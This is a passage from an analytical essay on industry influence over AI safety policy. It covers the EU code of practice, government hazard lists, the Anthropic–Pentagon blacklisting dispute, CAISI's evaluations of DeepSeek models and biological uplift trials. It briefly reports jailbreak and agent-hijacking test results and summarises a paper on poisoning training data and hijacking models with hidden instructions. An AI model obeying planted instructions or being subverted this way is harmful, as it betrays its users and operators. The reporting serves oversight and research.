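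Horizon's supporters reply that the government badly needs such people. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, a profile of the institute and its founder, notes that policymakers had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donors to fund the programme, says every fellow who had finished it stayed in policy or public service.

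That is a good answer to the suspicion that the fellowships supply AI companies with staff, but it doesn't address the complaint about the agenda. A fellow who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone and stays in government for 20 years will affect its priorities more than one who leaves for a company after a year.

The two sides disagree about whether attention to extreme dangers helps the industry. It could, if officials worried about future models and neglected the harm that present ones do. But some policies popular in the network are costly for technology companies. For example, the Washington Examiner notes that supporters of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement associated with Open Philanthropy, tend to favor export controls on advanced chips. Those controls reduce chipmakers' sales.

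The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, explains this influence without assuming a conspiracy. It draws on a theory about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because they profited from them. It argues that in AI, sincere campaigners persuade officials to concentrate on potential harms, and industry lobbyists then bend the resulting rules to suit their clients. This seems a plausible explanation for some rules. But anyone could use it to dismiss any safety concern that suits a company, so it can't replace checking whether the danger is real.

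Technology companies have also funded congressional staff. In a later article, which Wei and colleagues cite, Bordelon named Google and Microsoft among those paying for staff who worked on AI. The former congressional staffer in the interviews thought more technical expertise made an office somewhat less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. If so, philanthropists and companies may both be funding staff but pushing the agenda in different directions.

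### Who pays for the research

Companies fund university laboratories and conferences, and they supply the computing power that many academics need for research on large models. A researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. A large share had. The former congressional staffer said that a company can support people who already agree with it, so it does not need to change anyone's mind.

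Evaluators are in a similar position when the company they assess is also their customer. An auditor hired under the Accord might drop a line of enquiry to keep the contract, and readers of the report would not know it had come up. Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI. Medicine has much better evidence about company-funded research, because thousands of drug trials have been published, many without a company sponsor.

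A scoping review published in 2018 looked at how sponsorship affects the choice of research questions. It covered 36 studies of three kinds:

- Nineteen compared the topics of research with different sponsors. Industry tended to prefer work on products and activities that it could sell.
- Seven analysed companies' internal documents, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields of research by promoting topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions.
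- Ten used surveys and interviews. Researchers were generally aware that funding could influence their priorities.

The first result is unsurprising, since companies exist to sell things. The internal documents are the most informative evidence because they show what the companies intended. No comparable collection from AI companies is available, so the documents are only a reason to suspect AI companies of similar intentions. The preference for saleable research probably applies more directly to AI companies. A developer can sell a model with a filter against weapons questions, so it has a commercial reason to fund work on such filters. It has less reason to fund a study of whether some kinds of model are too dangerous to build.

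Even in medicine, the evidence is mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some earlier studies found that industry ties skewed academic agendas, while others found no significant effect. It also warns that surveys and interviews can miss influences that researchers don't notice in themselves. The interviews about AI policy have the same weakness.

The evidence about results is stronger. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall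 conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first figure and low for the second. They had only four papers on harmful side effects and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received the real treatment), so poor technique did not explain the gap. The bias must come from something the checks do not cover. For instance, a company might run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak rival.

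In the invented hospital trial, the choice between two reasonable thresholds reversed the verdict, even though the testers made no errors. The same applies to AI, so an official who checks only whether a company-funded test was done properly could miss the decision that mattered most.

The figure of 1.27 does not apply to AI testing. A drug trial tests whether a product works, and the sponsor nearly always wants it to. AI companies sometimes publish alarming results about their own models, so it is less obvious which result a sponsor would prefer. To estimate the bias, researchers would need many tests of the same models by both paid and unpaid evaluators. The US government could supply some of the unpaid tests, but its agreements with developers keep the results confidential.

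### Control of models and information

Officials cannot easily ask about something they don't know exists. One expert in the 2024 interviews gave the example of GPT-4. OpenAI published less about it than about its earlier models, although developers at the time normally released certain data. Others complained that companies would not reveal what was in their training data. A government tester who wanted to know whether a model had learned from dangerous biology papers would have to take the developer's word or try to infer it from the model's answers.

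Developers choose what information to release, and one interviewee described companies sharing selected examples of responsible behaviour to suggest that regulation was unnecessary. Developers also have some good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping useful details from rivals and thieves.

A company can also steer testers by giving them generous access to study a particular danger. OpenAI, for example, gave the UK AI Security Institute such access for a study of biological misuse. That is an obvious subject to study, but testers learn most about the dangers for which they have the best access. If developers offered this kind of help only on some subjects, the government's knowledge would grow unevenly even if officials chose their priorities without bias.

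### Safety policies that officials borrow

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, commits the company to stricter safeguards as its models gain more dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. One think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

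The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, looks like a case of companies steering what governments look at. The code helps developers comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These four risks match OpenAI's four categories from 2023 almost exactly.

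The match does not prove that governments copied the companies. The White House commitments of July 2023 mentioned biological and cyber dangers before either company's policy appeared. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, three months before the EU published a code that still included manipulation. If the drafters had simply been following OpenAI, they would probably have dropped manipulation too.

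The companies' approach to thresholds may have had more effect than their lists of hazards. The code asks each developer to write its own safety framework and to define and justify the level of risk it will accept. The EU's AI Office can object, but it starts from the company's proposal. The former congressional staffer said large companies may have a commercial motive for wanting this kind of rule, because they have already paid for the practices it would write into regulation, while their competitors would have to catch up.

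Independent experts wrote the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the process. The AI Office invited developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the work. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the workshops gave developers privileged access and that other participants had far less chance to discuss the drafts.

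The Commission explained that the code was addressed mainly to developers, and that the workshops were in addition to the meetings open to everyone. That is a fair reason to ask developers how long a test takes or whether a requirement is technically possible, but a weaker reason to give them extra time with the drafters to discuss which risks should count, because the people exposed to those risks have just as much at stake.

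The list of risks that developers must assess got shorter during drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, and a later one made assessing it optional. Developers had an interest in a shorter list, but the drafters also had to follow the AI Act, which concentrates on risks specific to the most capable models. The public record does not show whether the developers' interests or the Act had more influence.

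### When influence is not capture

Wei and colleagues call a policy regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. By this definition, a developer that persuades CAISSI to test for a real danger officials had overlooked has not captured it, because the test serves the public interest. It is also not capture if the NSA chooses a poor benchmark without help from any company. Lobbying totals and meeting lists can show that companies had a chance to influence a decision, but not that they brought it about or that it went against the public interest.

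The first condition is particularly hard to judge because people disagree about what the public interest is. When the researchers asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

Companies also want different things. In the Bores race, the network that wanted stronger safeguards spent nearly twice as much as its rival. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO itself notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI bill in Congress.

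The experts disagreed about why a company would ask for rules. Some thought that certain companies sincerely cared about public safety. Others suspected that companies wanted to embarrass competitors or make their own practices mandatory for everyone. The researchers add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Only three interviewees discussed companies using rules to affect competition. Most interviewees were more worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none.

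A company's motive matters less if officials also hear from others who can contest its proposal. Rivals will do some of this. OpenAI has good reason to point out a test that makes Anthropic's models look better than they are, and Anthropic has good reason to object to a threshold set so that OpenAI's models pass. But they are unlikely to challenge each other where their interests coincide, such as on how much of their training data an outside tester may see.

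## Which dangerous uses are examined, and which are left out?

Officials, experts and companies have drawn up many lists of AI hazards. The lists overlap on a few subjects and leave out many others. Seven of them are worth comparing:

- Executive Order 14409, the White House order of June 2026, under which the NSA judges how well models can hack;
- the risk report that the White House task force commissioned from PCAST in October, with the three areas that Gold reported;
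- the research agenda that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025;
- the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI;
- the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large group of experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio;
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025;
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in mid-2025.

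The table goes by the main categories in each list. A dash doesn't mean that nobody in the organisation thinks about the subject.

| Hazard | June order | PCAST report | UK institute | EU code | International report | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Biological or chemical weapons | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
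| Models escaping human control | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Manipulation of people | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Fraud | Partly | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Sexual images of children | – | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| Leaks of personal data | – | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Concentration of power | – | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Mass surveillance | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
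| Choice of military targets | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Several entries are marked "partly" because the coverage is limited or indirect. Anthropic promised in its policy to study hacking but set no threshold for it. Both companies tracked whether a model could do AI research by itself, which is related to human control but not the same thing. The EU code requires developers to assess four risks in every case. It also has a longer list of risks they should consider, including privacy, child abuse images and concentration of power.

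The June order deals with fraud only through prosecution. It tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it mentions the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. That instruction does not cover someone who breaks into no computers but uses AI to write fake love letters to defraud pensioners.

Almost every list of dangerous uses includes hacking and weapons. Only the June order omits weapons, but CAISI was already testing for weapons risks under its own agreements with developers. None of the lists has mass surveillance or military targeting as a main category, although governments already use AI for both.

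Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation, which is that some dangerous uses are easier to test for than others. Testers can ask a model to find a flaw in a program or plan the synthesis of a nerve agent, and an expert can mark the answer. Surveillance can rely on ordinary abilities. A model that summarises a tourist's travel diary can also summarise a dissident's phone records for the police, so testing its abilities would reveal little about the danger, which depends on who is asking and what they do next. Such tests would also reveal little about fraud, where each message may be harmless by itself and the harm comes from sending them in huge numbers.

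This explains why the subjects are hard to test before release, but not why officials haven't examined them in other ways, such as by inspecting how agencies use the models they buy. Hickok complains that the June order covers only cyber risks and leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety. Some narrowness is to be expected in a cybersecurity order, but her complaint has more force because the agency involved is the NSA. The order offers it early access to models that companies have trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people, and includes no safeguard for those people's privacy.

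### What companies would measure if left alone

Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, predicted in October 2026 what would happen if the six companies behind the Accord defined safety by themselves. According to his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, they would probably rely on three "narrow" measures:

- whether AI can develop itself automatically;
- how capable it is in hacking, biology and chemistry;
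- how controllable it is, and how well it does what its makers intend.

Nguyen thought other groups would add different subjects. National security officials would ask whether a model can produce classified insights, for instance by combining harmless public facts into a good guess about a secret operation. Civil society groups would ask whether a model leaks sensitive personal information, and would press for tests on child safety and on agents that violate people's privacy.

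Nguyen's prediction was not very risky, because OpenAI's framework had tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking and self-improvement since April 2025, and these make up most of Nguyen's list. A better test will come when the signatories of the Accord publish the standards they promised to work on. If they include personal data or child safety without pressure from officials, Nguyen will have been too pessimistic.

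The three measures would suit the companies because they concern what a model can do, and a developer can respond with a filter or more training. None of them covers who the customers are or how the company makes its money. A test for leaks of personal data, by contrast, would soon lead to questions about what the developer had put in the training data. But the international report also treats weapons, hacking and loss of control as serious risks, and most of the experts who wrote it don't work for developers. The three measures are reasonable to include, but the worry is that the companies would assess nothing else.

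### The AI Now Institute's complaint about weapons tests

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2024) object more strongly in *Mind the Gap*, a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They argue that the debate about dangerous uses of AI has concentrated on the hypothetical case of somebody building a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon with a chatbot's help. In their view, this has crowded out discussion of military AI already in use, where mistakes kill civilians.

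The paper mainly discusses military uses known as ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). Its examples include systems that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to suggest buildings and people as targets. Those systems were not chatbots, but the paper argues that commercial general-purpose models are starting to be used for the same work, and that this creates two dangers that weapons tests miss.

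One danger comes from the large amount of personal data in the internet text and images that developers use to train their models. This data is useful for finding and tracking targets, and nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from helping with that. A hostile state that obtains a commercial model therefore gains some of this ability too.

The other danger is to the armed forces that use the models. An attacker can plant false material where a developer will collect training data, or hijack the model with hidden instructions. An army that connects such a model to its own systems takes on these weaknesses. Khlaaf and her colleagues conclude that military systems and personal data may have to be kept entirely separate from commercial models.

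General-purpose models had reached military work less than 18 months after the paper appeared, which supports part of its case. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the Pentagon and other security agencies were using Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

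It is harder to show that attention to weapons caused the neglect of military AI. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but military AI is missing from the programmes in which governments and developers test frontier models. It might be missing even if nobody had worried about chatbots and biological weapons, because few governments want outsiders to examine their armies.

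### Does severity justify the order of priority?

Defenders of the usual lists reply that some harms are so much worse than others that they should come first. An engineered disease could kill millions of people in many countries, and no one could recall it, whereas a fraud victim loses money and may get it back. Testing before release is also most valuable for harms that nobody can undo, so it makes sense for a small testing centre to focus on those.

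This is a good argument, but it depends on how much a new model raises the chance of an engineered plague, which nobody knows. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a plague would kill ten million people and that errors by an AI targeting system kill 500 civilians a year. If the model raises the yearly chance of the plague by one in 10,000, it adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the plague deserves priority. If it raises the chance by one in 100,000, it adds 100, and the targeting system deserves priority. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities. Officials who prioritise the plague may be right, but they are relying on a judgement about probability as well as severity.

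The defenders can add that other bodies may still deal with a hazard left off these lists. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission pursues fraud, and the police and the FBI investigate child abuse images. Military lawyers review weapons, and a 2012 Pentagon directive called for human judgement over the use of force. If the testing institutes took on all of this work, they would do it worse than the specialists and would have less time for the subjects that only they can handle.

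The argument for leaving dangerous uses to specialists is fairly convincing for fraud and child abuse images, though the specialists may need help from people who understand the models. It is much weaker for surveillance and military targeting, because the agencies that are supposed to prevent abuse belong to the same government that would commit it. The European Union has the same gap, because its AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

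### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a frontier developer tried to use the terms of a contract to put surveillance and autonomous weapons on the agenda. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military customers than for the public. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

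For these two limits, Anthropic had to rely on its contract with the military. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to enforce the policy.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but it had not accepted.

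The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called use for all lawful purposes a "simple, commonsense request" and said that no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. Many people who dislike this administration would accept the general principle. Nobody elected Amodei, and a different chief executive might have set much worse limits.

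On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated its product as essential.

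Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then made the designation formal under two laws. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A customer with several suppliers loses very little when one developer declines a use it considers dangerous.

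The official case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who now helps lead the White House task force. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had wanted a say in operational decisions and had become "increasingly hostile" through the press.

### Two laws and two courts

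Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in March and again, after a full review of the record, on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model. The day after the designation, Michael had e-mailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans.

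The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

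Supporters of the Pentagon make a similar argument without accusing Anthropic of sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, as Lin said it was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid the supplier's other customers from dealing with it.

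On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies and military contractors.

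Both courts considered whether the Pentagon had followed the law when it blacklisted a supplier, so neither had to decide whether AI surveillance or autonomous weapons are dangerous. Before using each new Claude model, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it by giving it realistic tasks and comparing its answers with people's. The customer is therefore examining its own intended use, and no outsider has published a test of whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Amodei's claim that it isn't rests on Anthropic's own testing.

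The dispute also made it riskier for developers to put government uses on the agenda. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Another developer with similar doubts might well keep them to itself, even if it expected to win in court eventually.

### Britain changes the name and the scope

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

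The change removed some subjects and added others. The institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry). One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make sexual images of children. This is why Britain has a "yes" in two rows of the table where most other lists have a dash. The institute's researchers have also continued to study how AI influences people, including those who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

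Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of its own institute. His worry is understandable, because an AI system that wrongly refuses benefits or loans can harm many people even when no criminal is involved. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. Both may have been partly right. The institute had always put most of its effort into security, but after the announcement its staff and partners knew what not to expand into.

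No public evidence shows that a company asked for the change, though the timing invites speculation about who wanted it. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance had warned against excessive regulation. On the day of the renaming, the British government also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. So ministers had reasons to please both Washington and the industry. They also had an ordinary political reason for the change, because security is popular, unlike arguments about bias and free speech.

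### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models and their political slant, a subject that had little to do with weapons. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

It found the best American models ahead on almost every test of ability, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. The results on security were more striking:

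- When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey instructions that an attacker had planted to hijack them.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

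CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though behind the leading American ones, and found it much more heavily censored in Chinese than in English.

These findings are useful to anyone choosing a model to build a product on, and the jailbreak result is far too large to be due to chance in the sample. Critics mostly objected to the framing. Software developer Eric Hartford argued that CAISI had found no backdoor and no sign of spying, and that anyone can run DeepSeek's published models on their own computers without sending data to China. Many models resist jailbreaks poorly, and this can result from hurried training as easily as from hostile intent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted.

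The choice of what to examine matters more than any error in the measurements. CAISI tested whether models repeat the Chinese government's talking points but not whether they repeat the American government's. It also published detailed results on Chinese models, while its agreements with American developers keep most results about their unreleased models confidential. Readers therefore learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones.

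American developers benefit from this testing, because DeepSeek's cheap models compete with theirs. But the president who ordered it had made victory over China the centre of his AI policy, and he would probably have ordered it without any lobbying. Security is also a reason to test these models, regardless of commercial rivalry, because Chinese developers publish many of the most capable open models and American companies build products on them.

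## Do companies overstate or understate the dangers?

Biological weapons and hacking are on almost every list of dangerous AI uses, and developers test their models for both. Governments and outside researchers have examined some of the same models. Comparing their findings with the companies' own helps test the opposing accusations that companies overstate or understate the dangers.

Some critics think companies exaggerate the dangers. Saying that a model might help someone start a plague advertises how powerful it is, and frightened officials may write rules that only large developers can afford to follow. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that a flurry of news reports about AI and biological weapons, often featuring chief executives, later shaped policy. Staff of Cohere and Mistral, two smaller developers with their own reasons to dislike such rules, helped write the paper.

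Others think companies understate the dangers. An alarming result can delay a launch, force a company to pay for safeguards and help anyone who later sues it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this kind of charge.

Both accusations could be true. A company might exaggerate what its future models will do and play down the risk of the one it is about to sell.

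### What each accusation predicts

| What to compare | If companies overstate | If companies understate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of the same model | Less danger than the company reported | More danger than the company reported |
| The company's own tests | Easy exercises that soon give cause for alarm | Too few experts, or too little computing to bring out what the model can do |
| The company's thresholds | Low ones that models quickly cross | Ones that move up as models approach them |
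| Later corrections | Mostly downwards | Mostly upwards |

A company's motives are hard to judge from its decision to publish bad news. In September 2026 Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, reported that unnamed people had tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the radio station WDBO. A critic could call the report advertising, or could object that it came late because it covered misuse going back to the previous December.

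Honest mistakes can also look like exaggeration. In 2019, OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, a text generator that turned out to be harmless. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that the worry was reasonable at the time because OpenAI did not know what people would do with the model.

### Two biology trials from 2024

RAND and OpenAI published early uplift trials in January 2024. Both involved planning on paper and compared people who had an AI model and the internet with people who had only the internet.

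*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND trial. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios, and each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND funded the trial from gifts and its own income, and AI companies supplied access to two models.

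Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and teams without one scored 3.52. Chance could easily produce such a gap (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to use. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

OpenAI ran its own trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group its GPT-4 model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

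The two organisations drew different conclusions from similarly weak evidence. RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. OpenAI thought that GPT-4 might help experts find dangerous information, though it called the uplift mild at most. OpenAI's conclusion was more alarming, which fits the charge that companies exaggerate the dangers, but it also had better reason to worry because it had given its experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse risky questions. One of RAND's two models refused so often that its users went back to searching the internet.

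The trials were also not fully independent of each other. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote and graded the tasks in OpenAI's trial and supplied 18 of the 45 people who played attackers in RAND's.

### Anthropic's planning trials and its precaution

By 2025 Anthropic reported much larger effects. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company described controlled trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

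Anthropic paid for these trials. Each group had eight to ten people, recruited through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Outside graders make it harder for a company to bias the scores, but Anthropic still decided what the volunteers had to do.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against questions about weapons. It called this a precaution, saying it had not shown that the model could help an amateur make a weapon but could no longer confidently rule that out. The research group Epoch AI examined AI companies' tests for biological risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It found no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but still considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified.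 People who remember only the headline about stricter protections may think Anthropic claimed more than it did.

Anthropic had also run a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people did fairly basic work. Those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, and both groups did surprisingly well. The company published this result too, then helped pay for a much larger trial that might have contradicted its warnings.

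### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions. They worked with harmless materials on tasks that together resembled making a virus. Seventy-seven of them had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

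The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, funded the trial along with two non-profits, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, and staff from six technology companies helped with the trial's design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design, and researchers judged the samples without knowing who had used AI. The trial was therefore more independent than a company's internal test, although the industry was involved.

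Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This result weakens the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but it does not show that they were useless. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

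Subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had no commercial interest in the result, but they also expected a bigger effect. Before the results came out, they guessed that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish. A company could therefore have overestimated the uplift without a commercial motive.

It is also unclear how much danger a given uplift would imply. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

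### Novices at a computer, and biologists with doctorates

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) appeared in the same month as the laboratory results and seems to contradict them. AI raised novices' accuracy from roughly 5% to more than 17%, which is about four times the odds of answering correctly. Scale AI, which helped to run the study and sells AI tests, says novices with AI beat experts in the subject on several sets of questions.

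But these novices did no laboratory work. They answered questions and wrote code, and on one set of long virology tasks those with AI did slightly worse than those without it. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a researcher on the laboratory trial, explains why that trial was run. One OpenAI model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and nobody knew whether this would help a beginner do laboratory work.

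In spring 2026 Anthropic tested more skilled people with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete method for recreating a difficult virus. Graders checked each method for 18 possible mistakes that would make it fail. According to Anthropic, the 12 people using Mythos did significantly better than the six with only the internet, but still made 4.3 such mistakes on average. The company had said it would consider fewer than 1.8 notable.

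Ten biologists with Mythos also tried to plan a catastrophe, this time without a control group. Outside graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which is about whether a model can replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon.

Anthropic reached that conclusion by giving more weight to trials with people, in which Mythos fell short, than to automated virology tests, in which it passed the company's own mark. That was sensible after the disappointing laboratory results. But a company that wanted to play down a danger would also give less weight to automated tests whenever their results were alarming.

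### Claude Mythos and the British hacking tests

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it considered the model too good at finding software flaws. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, while Mowshowitz thought a public release would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser.

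The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It could compare the model with earlier ones because it had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

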